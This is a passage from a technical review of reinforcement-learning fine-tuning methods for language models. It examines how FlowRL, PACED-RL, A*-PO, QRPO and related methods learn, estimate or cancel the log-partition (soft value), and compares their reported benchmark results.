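If the reference policy solves a prompt half the time, the standardised rewards are $+1$ and $-1$, and for answers of 1,000 tokens the true $\log Z$ is 15.0. For a prompt it solves 10% of the time, a correct answer has a standardised reward of 3, and the true $\log Z$ is 45.0. At the start of training, the network's best fit is 0 for both prompts.

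Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the $\log Z$ values seen in FlowRL training. Values in this range are close to the best fit for an early policy and far from the true log-partition. The available evidence therefore suggests that joint training in FlowRL did not recover the true soft value.

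The policy was probably also far from the optimum of this loss. Liu and colleagues point out that dividing log-probabilities by length has the same effect as dividing the temperature by length. At 1,000 tokens, FlowRL's temperature $\tau$ of 1/15 becomes 1/15,000. An optimal policy at that temperature would almost never give a wrong answer to a problem it could solve, but FlowRL's 7-billion-parameter model got about a third of the MATH-500 problems wrong.

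### Proposition 4.1 and the "optimal" partition function

PACED-RL keeps the rewards at 0 and 1. It also replaces the fixed reference policy in the loss with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. *Beyond Normalization* states the connection with accuracy in Proposition 4.1. With $p_{\text{old}}$ for the success rate of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ on a prompt, it reads

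$$p_{\text{old}}(x) = \tau \log Z^*(x) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The proof takes the average loss over answers from $\pi_{\text{old}}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

and differentiates it with respect to $\log Z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

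$$\log Z^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the reward is the success rate, the average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and multiplying by $\tau$ gives the proposition.

The algebra is correct, but the name $Z^*$ is misleading. The paper calls it the optimal partition function, and earlier defines $Z$ as the true partition function, a sum over all possible answers. The proof holds the current policy fixed and finds the number that best fits that policy's residuals, without using the sum. So $\tau \log Z^*$ is the fitted value for the current policy, which generally differs from the true soft value until the policy is optimal.

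At PACED-RL's temperature of 0.05, the two quantities are far apart. The next table gives both for a policy that still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is also the reference policy for the true soft value.

| Success rate | Fitted value | True soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.770 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.885 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.995 |

For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the fitted value could reach 0.965 only if $\tau$ times the KL divergence were about 0.465. The researchers estimated this term during training and found that its mean never exceeded 0.004 in absolute value. Some prompts could be well above the mean, but because a KL divergence can't be negative, fewer than one in a hundred could reach 0.465 if the true mean were 0.004. The network is therefore fitting something very close to the success rate.

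At every step, PACED-RL computes $\tau \log Z$ for all prompts in the dataset and trains on those closest to 0.5, because earlier work found that models learn the most per answer from prompts of medium difficulty. This selection depends on the network not having learned the true soft value. If it had, a value of 0.5 would mean a success rate of $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000, and the method would fill its batches with prompts on which all eight answers were almost certain to be wrong.

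The training runs show that this did not happen. Moving the target from 0.5 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9 shifted the accuracy on the selected training prompts in the same direction. A target of 0.9 gave the fastest early gains in test accuracy but soon levelled off, and 0.1 gave the weakest results. The shift in training accuracy is better evidence about the level of $\log Z$ than a correlation would be, since it shows that the numbers work as success rates and not just as a ranking.

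A more direct check tested the effect of the KL term, which PACED-RL leaves out of its estimate. Every five steps, the researchers drew 512 random prompts and selected the 128 closest to the target, once with the term and once without it. The two selections were almost identical throughout training. Estimating the term required extra sampling, which lengthened each step by 70% for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one.

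Since $\log Z$ ends up close to the mean reward divided by $\tau$, PACED-RL's policy loss is close to the Kimi method's. PACED-RL in effect trains a network to predict the mean reward that Kimi computes from the answers, with the advantage that the prediction is available before any answers are generated.

### How well the estimates predict accuracy

PACED-RL's network also has three layers, but its inputs are hidden states from a frozen copy of the base model, computed once for each prompt, so no gradient from $\log Z$ can reach the policy. The network has its own optimiser with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 100 times the policy's. For the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, evaluating the network on every prompt in the dataset takes about 0.04 seconds of a 308-second training step.

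Frozen features limit what the network can represent. Its input doesn't change when the policy improves, so its weights have to change instead. PACED-RL trains them on new answers from each step.

On randomly sampled prompts from two maths datasets, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the estimates and observed accuracy both stayed above 0.5 after about 20 steps. This rules out pure noise, but the estimates are only moderately accurate, since a Pearson correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation between prompts. Some of the shortfall comes from the observed accuracies, which are themselves estimates. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each observation came from eight answers, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.89, so most of the gap between 0.5 and 1 would still be the network's own error.

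A harder test used pairs of maths problems that differ by a small edit. In one example the task is to find the range of $(x^2 + 3x + 2)/(x + 2)$, where the denominator cancels. Changing the denominator to $x$ removes the cancellation and makes the problem harder. The researchers counted how often the network gave the harder version the lower predicted accuracy:

| Training step | Pairs in the right order |
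|---|---|
| 30 | 65.2% |
| 60 | 67.0% |
| 90 | 67.7% |
| 120 | 69.9% |
| 150 | 69.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network responds to more than a problem's topic or general wording. It still gets almost a third of the pairs wrong. However, the test assumes that the edited problem is harder for this model, which may not be true of every pair, so the best possible score could be below 100%.

Estimates of this quality were good enough to help with selecting prompts. On five maths benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.1% with PACED-RL, compared with 29.1% for GRPO and 27.1% for FlowRL. Part of the gain came from storing correct answers and replaying those from prompts where the estimate was most wrong. Without replay, the average was 30.2%. MoPPS, which has no value network and uses a running record of past success rates to select prompts, averaged 30.4%. The comparison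 is loose because the methods differ in other ways, but it suggests that a learned $\log Z$ is a usable substitute for keeping records, with no sign here that it works better.

### Random numbers in place of the network

Liu and colleagues asked whether FlowRL's policy makes any use of $\log Z$. They removed the network and at every step drew the number at random from the normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 36.19%, against 35.61% for the learned version. (Their results table has 35.63%.) They conclude that the network adds little beyond a noisy bias. The individual benchmarks, and a second run at 32 billion parameters, give a less tidy picture:

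| Benchmark | 7B, learned | 7B, random | 32B, learned | 32B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.4% | 12.1% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 9.4% | 21.9% | 16.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 54.5% | 62.7% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| MATH-500 | 67.0% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 72.9% |
| Minerva | 31.4% | 26.3% | 38.2% | 27.8% |
| Olympiad | 34.6% | 37.3% | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| Average | 35.6% | 36.2% | 48.4% | 44.7% |

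At 7 billion parameters, each version scores higher on three benchmarks, with differences of up to eight points in either direction. At 32 billion, the learned version is 3.7 points ahead on average, but the comparison isn't clean enough to show that the learned $\log Z$ starts to matter in larger models. The scores for learned $\log Z$ match those in the FlowRL paper on every benchmark, so they appear to come from Zhu and colleagues' runs rather than new ones. Differences in software or evaluation between the two sets of runs could account for several points.

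A more basic problem is that the random numbers were small. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and the residual is $\log Z - 15\hat r$. Since $\hat r$ has a mean of zero and a variance of one in each group, the mean squared residual is 225 when $\log Z = 0$. Drawing $\log Z$ from Liu and colleagues' distribution raises it to 226.25, an increase of 0.6%. Noise of this size would hardly affect the policy, wherever the policy's data came from. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the true log-partition of 15 would double the mean squared residual to 450, making the updates much noisier than the random draws did.

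The experiment shows that FlowRL's policy doesn't need whatever its network learned, but not that a policy can tolerate large errors in $\log Z$. It also provides no evidence about a network trained on unstandardised rewards.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that the value of $\log Z$ doesn't matter. A variant labelled "ConstantLogZ" averaged 25.3%, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. If random draws around 0.5 were harmless, a constant of 0.5 should have done at least as well. But it is unclear what this variant tested, because Liu and colleagues don't give the constant, and elsewhere they cite the same set of results as evidence about a different loss, which minimises the variance of the implied $\log Z$.

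They also ran a small synthetic experiment whose target was a mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, FlowRL produced nearly identical samples with a learned $\log Z$ and with a random one. Both sets were spread almost evenly instead of clustering around the three centres. Unlike the maths scores, this experiment tests coverage of the target as well as reward. But both versions failed in the same way, and the cause could be unrelated to $\log Z$.

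### Exploding gradients and short training

Liu and colleagues also argue that the network makes training unstable. In Zhu and colleagues' public training logs, they found gradient norms above one million in 55 of 421 steps, with the largest about $10^{17}$. The median over the remaining steps was still about 1,100, compared with averages of 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL.

GFlowRL computes $\log Z$ from each group of answers and also limits how far any single residual can exceed a set range. A version without that limit still had an average gradient norm of only 0.6, so the limit isn't the main reason its gradients are small. This suggests that the learned network is the source of the trouble, but the runs also differed in temperature and other settings. The logs contain only one norm per step, which doesn't separate the policy's gradient from the network's.

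Liu and colleagues attribute the noise and instability to the learning-horizon mismatch between the pretrained policy and the new network. They argue that $\log Z$ is effectively a random function of the prompt for most of training.

PACED-RL is evidence against training length as the whole explanation. Its network also started from random weights, yet after about 20 steps its estimates had a correlation above 0.5 with observed accuracy. It had advantages that FlowRL's network may have lacked, including a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, where Zhu and colleagues list only $10^{-6}$. Its rewards were also not standardised, which left the network something to learn. The timing of the explosions also fits poorly with the mismatch explanation. They began at step 106, but a network that had not learned yet should cause the most trouble at the beginning.

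The instability is still a serious practical objection. FlowRL failed to converge on maths with two mixture-of-experts models, of 30 and 235 billion parameters, which route each token through only part of the network. GFlowRL trained stably on both. Liu and colleagues blame the learned $\log Z$, but they don't report a run with random numbers on these models, which would have helped to isolate the cause.

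GFlowRL also scored higher where both methods worked. It averaged 40.9% on the six maths benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with FlowRL's 35.6%, and its Codeforces programming rating was 1646, compared with 1549. Little of the maths gain seems to come from a better $\log Z$, because without the limit on residuals GFlowRL averaged 37.0%, less than one point above FlowRL with random numbers.

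### How a value can be informative and still not help the policy

The two papers tested different networks for different purposes.

| | FlowRL, as Liu and colleagues tested it | PACED-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Standardised within each group | 0 or 1 |
| Reference in the loss | Initial model | Previous version of the policy |
| Temperature | 1/15, with log-probabilities divided by length | 0.05 |
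| Network's input | Language model's hidden states | Frozen hidden states |
| Best-fitting $\tau \log Z$ | Near zero for every prompt | Near the success rate |
| Main test | Accuracy of the trained policy | Prediction of accuracy on a prompt |

The choice of reward alone could make one $\log Z$ informative and the other not. *Beyond Normalization* extends Proposition 4.1 to rewards of $a$ for a wrong answer and $b$ for a correct one, which makes $\tau \log Z^*$ equal to $a + (b - a)\,p_{\text{old}}$ plus the KL term. FlowRL's standardisation sets a new $a$ and $b$ for each group so that $a + (b - a)\,p_{\text{old}}$ is always zero, so the network cannot learn the success rate $p_{\text{old}}$ from this term.

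Even if FlowRL's network had learned every prompt's success rate perfectly, its policy would probably have gained little, because an offset to the value cancels out of the average on-policy update. An accurate $\log Z$ can make the updates less noisy, but sampling eight answers per prompt and standardising the rewards already achieves most of that reduction.

A value can therefore track difficulty well enough to choose prompts without being useful in the policy's loss. This way of reconciling the two papers is an inference, since neither tests one network for both uses. *Beyond Normalization* comes closest to testing it, reporting that FlowRL learned faster and scored higher after a batch estimate replaced its network. PACED-RL did better still, but it also used prompt selection and replay, which both use $\log Z$ outside the loss. The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest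 on whether a learned $\log Z$ improves the policy's update.

The cancellation is only approximate in practice because both methods use each batch of answers for several updates, and the policy changes between them. Exact probability ratios would restore the cancellation, but FlowRL clips its ratios. The nine-point drop without the ratios suggests that using answers from even a slightly older policy can hurt performance, but the experiment doesn't show whether errors in $\log Z$ caused the drop.

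### Why logged data remain an open case

Neither result carries over to training on a fixed log of answers from other policies. In that setting, an error in the value changes the policy's average update, as the DRO analysis showed, so a network that is harmless in FlowRL could seriously degrade the policy.

The random-number experiment would be a weak test even on logged data. Liu and colleagues drew new numbers at every step, so every prompt's draws average to 0.5 over many steps. A trained network that overestimates a prompt's value at one step will probably still overestimate it at the next, pushing the policy in the same direction each time. Logs with one answer per prompt also don't allow standardisation, so the value has to account for differences in prompt difficulty that FlowRL's rewards never contain.

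PACED-RL's estimate would also start near the success rate in the log rather than the current policy's. If 90% of the logged answers to a prompt are correct but the current policy solves it only half the time, the method would skip a prompt it should choose.

PACED-RL uses older answers only in its replay buffer, which supplies at most 128 stored answers alongside 1,024 fresh ones in the maths runs. All the stored answers are correct, so fitting $\log Z$ to them would raise its estimates. The pseudocode avoids this by updating $\log Z$ on fresh answers only, although the text presents replay partly as a way to calibrate $\log Z$.

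A useful offline experiment would train the same policy on the same logged data three times: with the learned values, with a constant, and with the learned values shuffled between prompts and held fixed. Shuffling keeps the same set of values but removes their information about each prompt. If the policy trained on shuffled values did as well as the other two, that would greatly strengthen the case that $\log Z$ is dispensable.

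## Methods that cancel the value or estimate it separately

If a policy can learn without an accurate value, the value network may be unnecessary. Several methods keep the squared residual but train only the policy. Some cancel $V(x)$ by comparing responses to the same prompt, some estimate it from samples, and one changes the reward so that a formula gives the soft value. All of them need data that a log with one rating per prompt doesn't contain.

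### Comparing responses to the same prompt

For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt, both residuals contain the same $V(x)$, so subtraction removes it:

$$\delta(x,y) - \delta(x,y') = r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right].$$

REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) squares this difference. DPO uses only the bracketed term, which it passes through an S-shaped curve to predict which response a judge will prefer.

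With $K$ responses to a prompt, write $g_i = r_i - \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the $i$-th one. The value that minimises the squared residuals is the group mean $\bar g$, and inserting it leaves the variance:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} (g_i - \bar g)^2 = \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{i,j}(g_i - g_j)^2.$$

The right side is half the average of REBEL's loss over all pairs, so group and pairwise cancellation are the same method when the pairwise loss covers every pair in the group. GFlowNet researchers call the group version VarGrad. Bartoldson and colleagues use it in Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony and estimate $\log Z$ as $\bar g/\tau$. GFlowRL's batch estimate has the same form.

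Fawkes and Hartford stop the gradient through this estimate. This makes no difference for a plain group average, because the deviations $g_i - \bar g$ sum to zero, so any gradient through $\bar g$ cancels.

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) builds its losses on the same fact, that $g$ is equal for every possible response under the optimal policy, and calls it "generation consistency". In *FlowBalance*, Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) prove that the group loss is zero exactly when every probability ratio within the group is correct. The loss therefore removes one common offset from a group of $N$ responses and leaves $N-1$ independent comparisons. In their idealised Gaussian calculation with 32 responses, the estimation risk when using all the comparisons was 2.92% of the risk when using one comparison per group.

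With a single response, $\bar g = g_1$ and the loss is zero for every policy, so there is no training signal. The same is true of $K$ copies of one response, which also have zero variance. Such copies can arise in Bartoldson and colleagues' system, which samples with replacement when a prompt has fewer than $K$ distinct responses in its buffer.

### What cancellation leaves undetermined

Minimising the joint loss over a free $V$ gives the group loss, up to a constant factor, so the same policies minimise both losses. In the three-response example, if the data contain only the first two responses, both $(0.819, 0.181, 0)$ and $(0.184, 0.041, 0.775)$ still minimise the group loss. Eliminating $V$ therefore does not further constrain the total probability of the seen responses.

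Cancellation also discards information about whether a group is good as a whole. Suppose a prompt's soft value is 0.5 and its log contains two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Subtracting the true value gives both answers a positive initial push, 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Subtracting the group mean instead gives $+0.05$ and $-0.05$, so training begins by making the second answer less likely even though its reward is well above the soft value. Matrenok and colleagues give this conflict as a reason to use absolute rewards.

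Fresh samples reduce both problems. If probability drifts to an unseen response, that response will eventually appear in a batch and training can correct the drift, which can't happen with a fixed log.

Huang and colleagues compare FlowBalance, which estimates the log-partition $\log Z$ from each group, with FlowRL, which learns it. FlowBalance's average score on five maths benchmarks was 64.3 with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 63.2 for FlowRL, and 67.6 compared with 65.9 with an 8-billion-parameter model. But FlowBalance also adds "self-guidance", in which a frozen copy of the policy sees the reference solution and rescores the sampled tokens. Huang and colleagues credit the gain to this addition. Their sweep tests guidance weights of 1, 2 and 3 but not 0, and the average falls from 67.6 to 66.0 as the weight rises, so the results don't show how much of the gain, if any, comes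 from the group estimate.

### Values up to a constant

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, extend cancellation to unfinished responses. Their method, GN-IVO, aims to give credit to individual reasoning steps without the value networks of OREO and DQO. In units of $\tau$, the soft value of a prefix $y_{<t}$ is

$$v(x, y_{<t}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau} \,\middle|\, y_{<t}\right].$$

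The reference here is the previous version of the policy. GN-IVO samples $K$ complete responses from it, cuts them all at the same random step, and trains estimates $\hat v_i$ of the prefix values with the loss

$$-\sum_{i} e^{r_i/\tau} \log \frac{e^{\hat v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat v_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every $\hat v_i$ in the group does not change this loss. Choi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the minimiser is $\hat v = v + \log C_t(x)$, where the offset $\log C_t(x)$ depends on the prompt and the step but not on the prefix. The final algorithm replaces $\hat v$ with the policy's log-ratio on the prefix, so it needs no value network.

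Like the offsets discussed earlier, this one does not harm the policy or a search that compares partial answers after the same number of steps. However, it makes the values unsuitable for choosing prompts by difficulty. They also cannot provide the absolute threshold that the squared residual requires when a prompt has a single response. Because $C_t$ may also differ between steps, a fall in value from one step to the next does not necessarily mean an error.

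The offset is less arbitrary in the policy version because, under coverage, the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length must sum to one. The offset must therefore be $-\log Z(x)$ at every step, so changes between steps are meaningful and only the prompt's soft value is unknown.

For stability, Choi and colleagues' implementation departs from the theorem by dividing the weights $e^{r_i/\tau}$ by their sum within the group. For example, two prefixes might have success rates of 50% and 10%, with $\tau = 0.1$ and one response from each in the group. Their soft values correspond to odds of 5 to 1, but the average normalised weights are 0.70 and 0.30, or odds of 2.3 to 1, because a group in which both responses fail now has as much influence as a group with a success. The ranking is unchanged in this example, but the gap between the two values shrinks by almost half. Choi and colleagues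 report better results than standard reinforcement-learning baselines on text generation and maths, but these results are evidence about the policy, not about the size of these gaps.

### Estimating the soft value before training

The definition of $V^*$ involves only the reference policy, so one can estimate it before training starts. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A\*-PO. For every training prompt they draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and compute

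$$\hat V(x) = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\tau}\right).$$

They then hold $\hat V$ fixed and train the policy on the squared residual, using one fresh response per prompt. If $\hat V$ were exact and the data had coverage, $\pi^*$ would be the only minimiser, and no policy error could affect the value.

The weakness is rare successes. Take a prompt with a success rate of 1%, rewards of 0 and 1, $\tau = 0.05$ and eight samples. The soft value is

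$$V^* = 0.05 \log\left(0.01\,e^{20} + 0.99\right) = 0.770.$$

| Successes among eight samples | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.896 |
| 2 or more | 0.3% | 0.931 or higher |

No outcome comes close to 0.770, and the average estimate is 0.07. A 95% chance of seeing even one success takes about 300 samples.

A\*-PO's training responses come from the current policy, so errors in $\hat V$ mainly add noise. With an estimate of 0, a wrong answer to this prompt initially gets no push and a correct one gets a push of 1 instead of 0.23. Brantley and colleagues optionally drop every prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong. With eight samples, this shortened training by 28% and gave the best accuracy in that comparison, but the policy would usually never train on the 1% prompt.

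Their error bound has a term proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\min\{e^{1/\tau} - 1,\; 1/v\}^2}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $v$ is the lowest success rate on any prompt. At small $\tau$, lowering $v$ from 5% to 1% requires 25 times as many samples for the same guarantee, and halving this term requires 16 times as many.

In practice, Brantley and colleagues use two temperatures, 0.5 to compute the value and 0.001 to train the policy. This makes the estimate far less sensitive to a lucky sample, but the result is no longer the soft value of the policy's training objective. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the value is 0.717 at the first temperature and 0.999 at the second. For the prompt with a 1% success rate, the two values are 0.031 and 0.995. A\*-PO therefore uses a value between the mean reward and the soft value.

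The choice of estimate still affected performance. On the MATH dataset with a 3-billion-parameter model, training reward rose almost steadily as $N$ went from 1 to 32, while test accuracy levelled off at about $N = 8$. Performance also improved as the value's temperature fell from infinity, where the estimate is the mean reward, to about 1/8. Brantley and colleagues suggest that an even lower temperature would set a target the model can't reach. They interpret the lower regression loss at larger $N$ as a sign that the estimates of $V^*$ are more accurate. On fresh samples, though, that loss is lowest when $\hat V$ matches the current policy's own soft value, so the loss alone can't establish how accurately $\hat V$ estimates $V^*$.

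Their experiments also compare different ways of handling the value. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH:

| Method | Source of the value | Training time | Peak GPU memory | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned network | 20.5 hours | 92.8% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | Mean of two responses | 20.2 hours | 77.8% | 73.2% | 55.9% |
| REBEL | Cancelled between two responses | 14.7 hours | 98.8% | 74.6% | 56.9% |
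| A\*-PO | Estimated before training | 11.0 hours | 76.6% | 76.2% | 56.3% |

The sampling error on 500 test problems is about two points, so it's hard to tell which method is more accurate. A\*-PO is clearly faster, even when its sampling stage is counted. With a smaller model and much longer answers, A\*-PO and PPO both averaged about 21.5% on four competition tests, but A\*-PO took 49 hours and PPO took 88. PPO trains its value network to predict expected reward using a separate loss, so these results don't compare A\*-PO with a method that trains the value jointly with the policy on the squared residual.

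### Estimating it again during training

A value computed once becomes out of date when the reference policy changes. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) introduces a successor, OAPL, which periodically copies the policy to the system that generates responses. This lagging copy is also the reference policy. OAPL computes $\hat V$ from each group of responses and trains the policy on the same group.

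Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, examine what such a loss optimises. Let $A = r - \hat V$ be the target for the policy's log-ratio in units of reward. The behaviour depends on

$$m = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{A(x,y)/\tau}\right],$$

which equals $e^{(V^* - \hat V)/\tau}$ when $\hat V$ is a fixed number. If $\hat V$ is too low, $m$ exceeds 1, and the fitted policy raises high-reward responses less than the exponential rule $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{A/\tau}$ prescribes. If $\hat V$ is too high, $m$ is below 1, and the update becomes more aggressive than that rule. Sakhi and colleagues warn that the policy is then prone to lose its variety. The exact soft value lies on the boundary, where a small error in either direction changes the regime.

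Estimates from finite groups fall on the aggressive side. Within each group, the average of $e^{A/\tau}$ is exactly 1, but the squared loss makes the policy fit each response's average target across groups. Because the exponential is convex, averaging the targets before exponentiating can only lower $m$. For the 1% prompt with groups of eight and $\tau = 0.05$, the average target is 0.10 for a correct answer and $-0.06$ for a wrong one, which gives $m = 0.37$.

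This provides a reason for using a higher temperature for the value, since it moves the estimate towards the group's mean reward and $m$ back above 1. Sakhi and colleagues propose a rule without a second temperature:

$$\hat V(x) = \bar r - \tau,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group. Convexity now works in the other direction and guarantees that $m$ is at least $e \approx 2.7$. In their experiments, this rule was less sensitive than OAPL to the temperature and more stable on outdated responses. The better value for training was thus below the mean reward and even further below the true soft value.

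### A reward whose value is known

Estimating $Z$ by sampling gets much harder when rewards have no upper limit. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, a usable estimate needs about $10^{40}$ samples. This is because rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean dominate the exponential average, and no sample of realistic size would contain one.

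Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) doesn't need to estimate the soft value, because the quantile rewards described earlier give every prompt the same known soft value. The policy can therefore train on single logged responses, without a value network and without cancelling the value. QRPO must instead compute the quantiles, which requires reference responses and a reward function to score them. The method also allows other reward shapes, because for any function $f(q)$ of the quantile $q$, $Z$ can be computed as the integral of $e^{f(q)/\tau}$ from 0 to 1.

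At small $\tau$, the optimal policy for the quantile reward approximates drawing $1/\tau + 1$ responses from the reference policy and keeping the best, which means 11 responses at $\tau = 0.1$. When the original rewards are 0 and 1, using quantiles can change the optimal policy drastically. For the prompt with a 1% success rate, a wrong answer has a quantile of 0.99, because 99% of responses score no higher, and a correct answer has a quantile of 1. Because the gap is only 0.01, the optimal success rate at $\tau = 0.05$ is 1.2%, compared with above 99.99% under the original reward. Calculating $Z$ in this case also requires the success rate, which was the quantity that was hard to estimate before.

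Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on rewards that they could treat as continuous. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. In chat, after training on UltraFeedback, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 49.8% with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO, but Mistral's was 38.8% with both. These results support using absolute rewards with a known value over cancelling the value. They don't include a comparison with joint training, because Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO, partly for lack of an open implementation.

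### The mean reward as a substitute

The Kimi method subtracts the group's mean reward instead of an estimate of the soft value. Xu and colleagues found that this substitution adds a penalty. Because of this penalty, an exact update on the 1% prompt at $\tau = 0.05$ would raise the success rate to only 38% with the mean reward, compared with more than 99.99% with the soft value.

The mean reward is also steadier in small groups. Suppose one of eight responses is correct, and the value for a wrong response is estimated from the other seven. The soft-value estimate then gives that wrong response a target log-ratio of $-18$, which corresponds to making it about 70 million times less likely. With the mean reward, the target is $-2.9$, or 17 times less likely. If the one correct response had been wrong, both targets would have been 0. The mean also requires only rewards, while the VarGrad estimate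 also requires the current policy's log-probabilities for the whole group. However, the mean needs a group of more than one response, because the mean of a single reward is that reward, which makes the target 0 for any response.

### What joint training offers in exchange

Joint training is the only one of these approaches that can learn both a policy and a value from a fixed log with one rated response per prompt when new responses can't be rated.

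| Method | Responses needed per prompt | Needs ratings for new responses | Value available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 | No | A network that accepts any prompt |
| Pair or group cancellation | At least 2 | No | None stored |
| A\*-PO | 8 reference responses, then 1 per update | Yes | One number per training prompt |
| QRPO | 1, plus 1 to 20 reference responses | Yes | The same constant for every prompt |
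| Mean reward | At least 2 | No | None stored |

Of the approaches in the table, only the one in the first row can use a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as it is. Cancellation needs a second response to the same prompt, which the log lacks. A\*-PO and QRPO need scores for reference responses, so someone would first have to train a reward model. KTO can also learn a policy from such a log, but it doesn't learn a value.

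A value network can also score new prompts without generating any answers, so the computation spent training it is spread over many uses. PACED-RL uses its network to screen the whole dataset at every step, and OREO's network can score partial answers during a search. A\*-PO's stored values cover only the training prompts and describe the initial policy, so updating them requires sampling again. Reuse matters little when values are needed only to train a policy, and comparisons with learned values so far show no clear loss of accuracy from leaving the network out.

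With one response per prompt, however, the network has to infer the level of the value from similar prompts. Checking that inference would require rated samples from the reference policy, which would also make A\*-PO or QRPO an option. The learned value is therefore hardest to verify on the logs where joint training is most needed.
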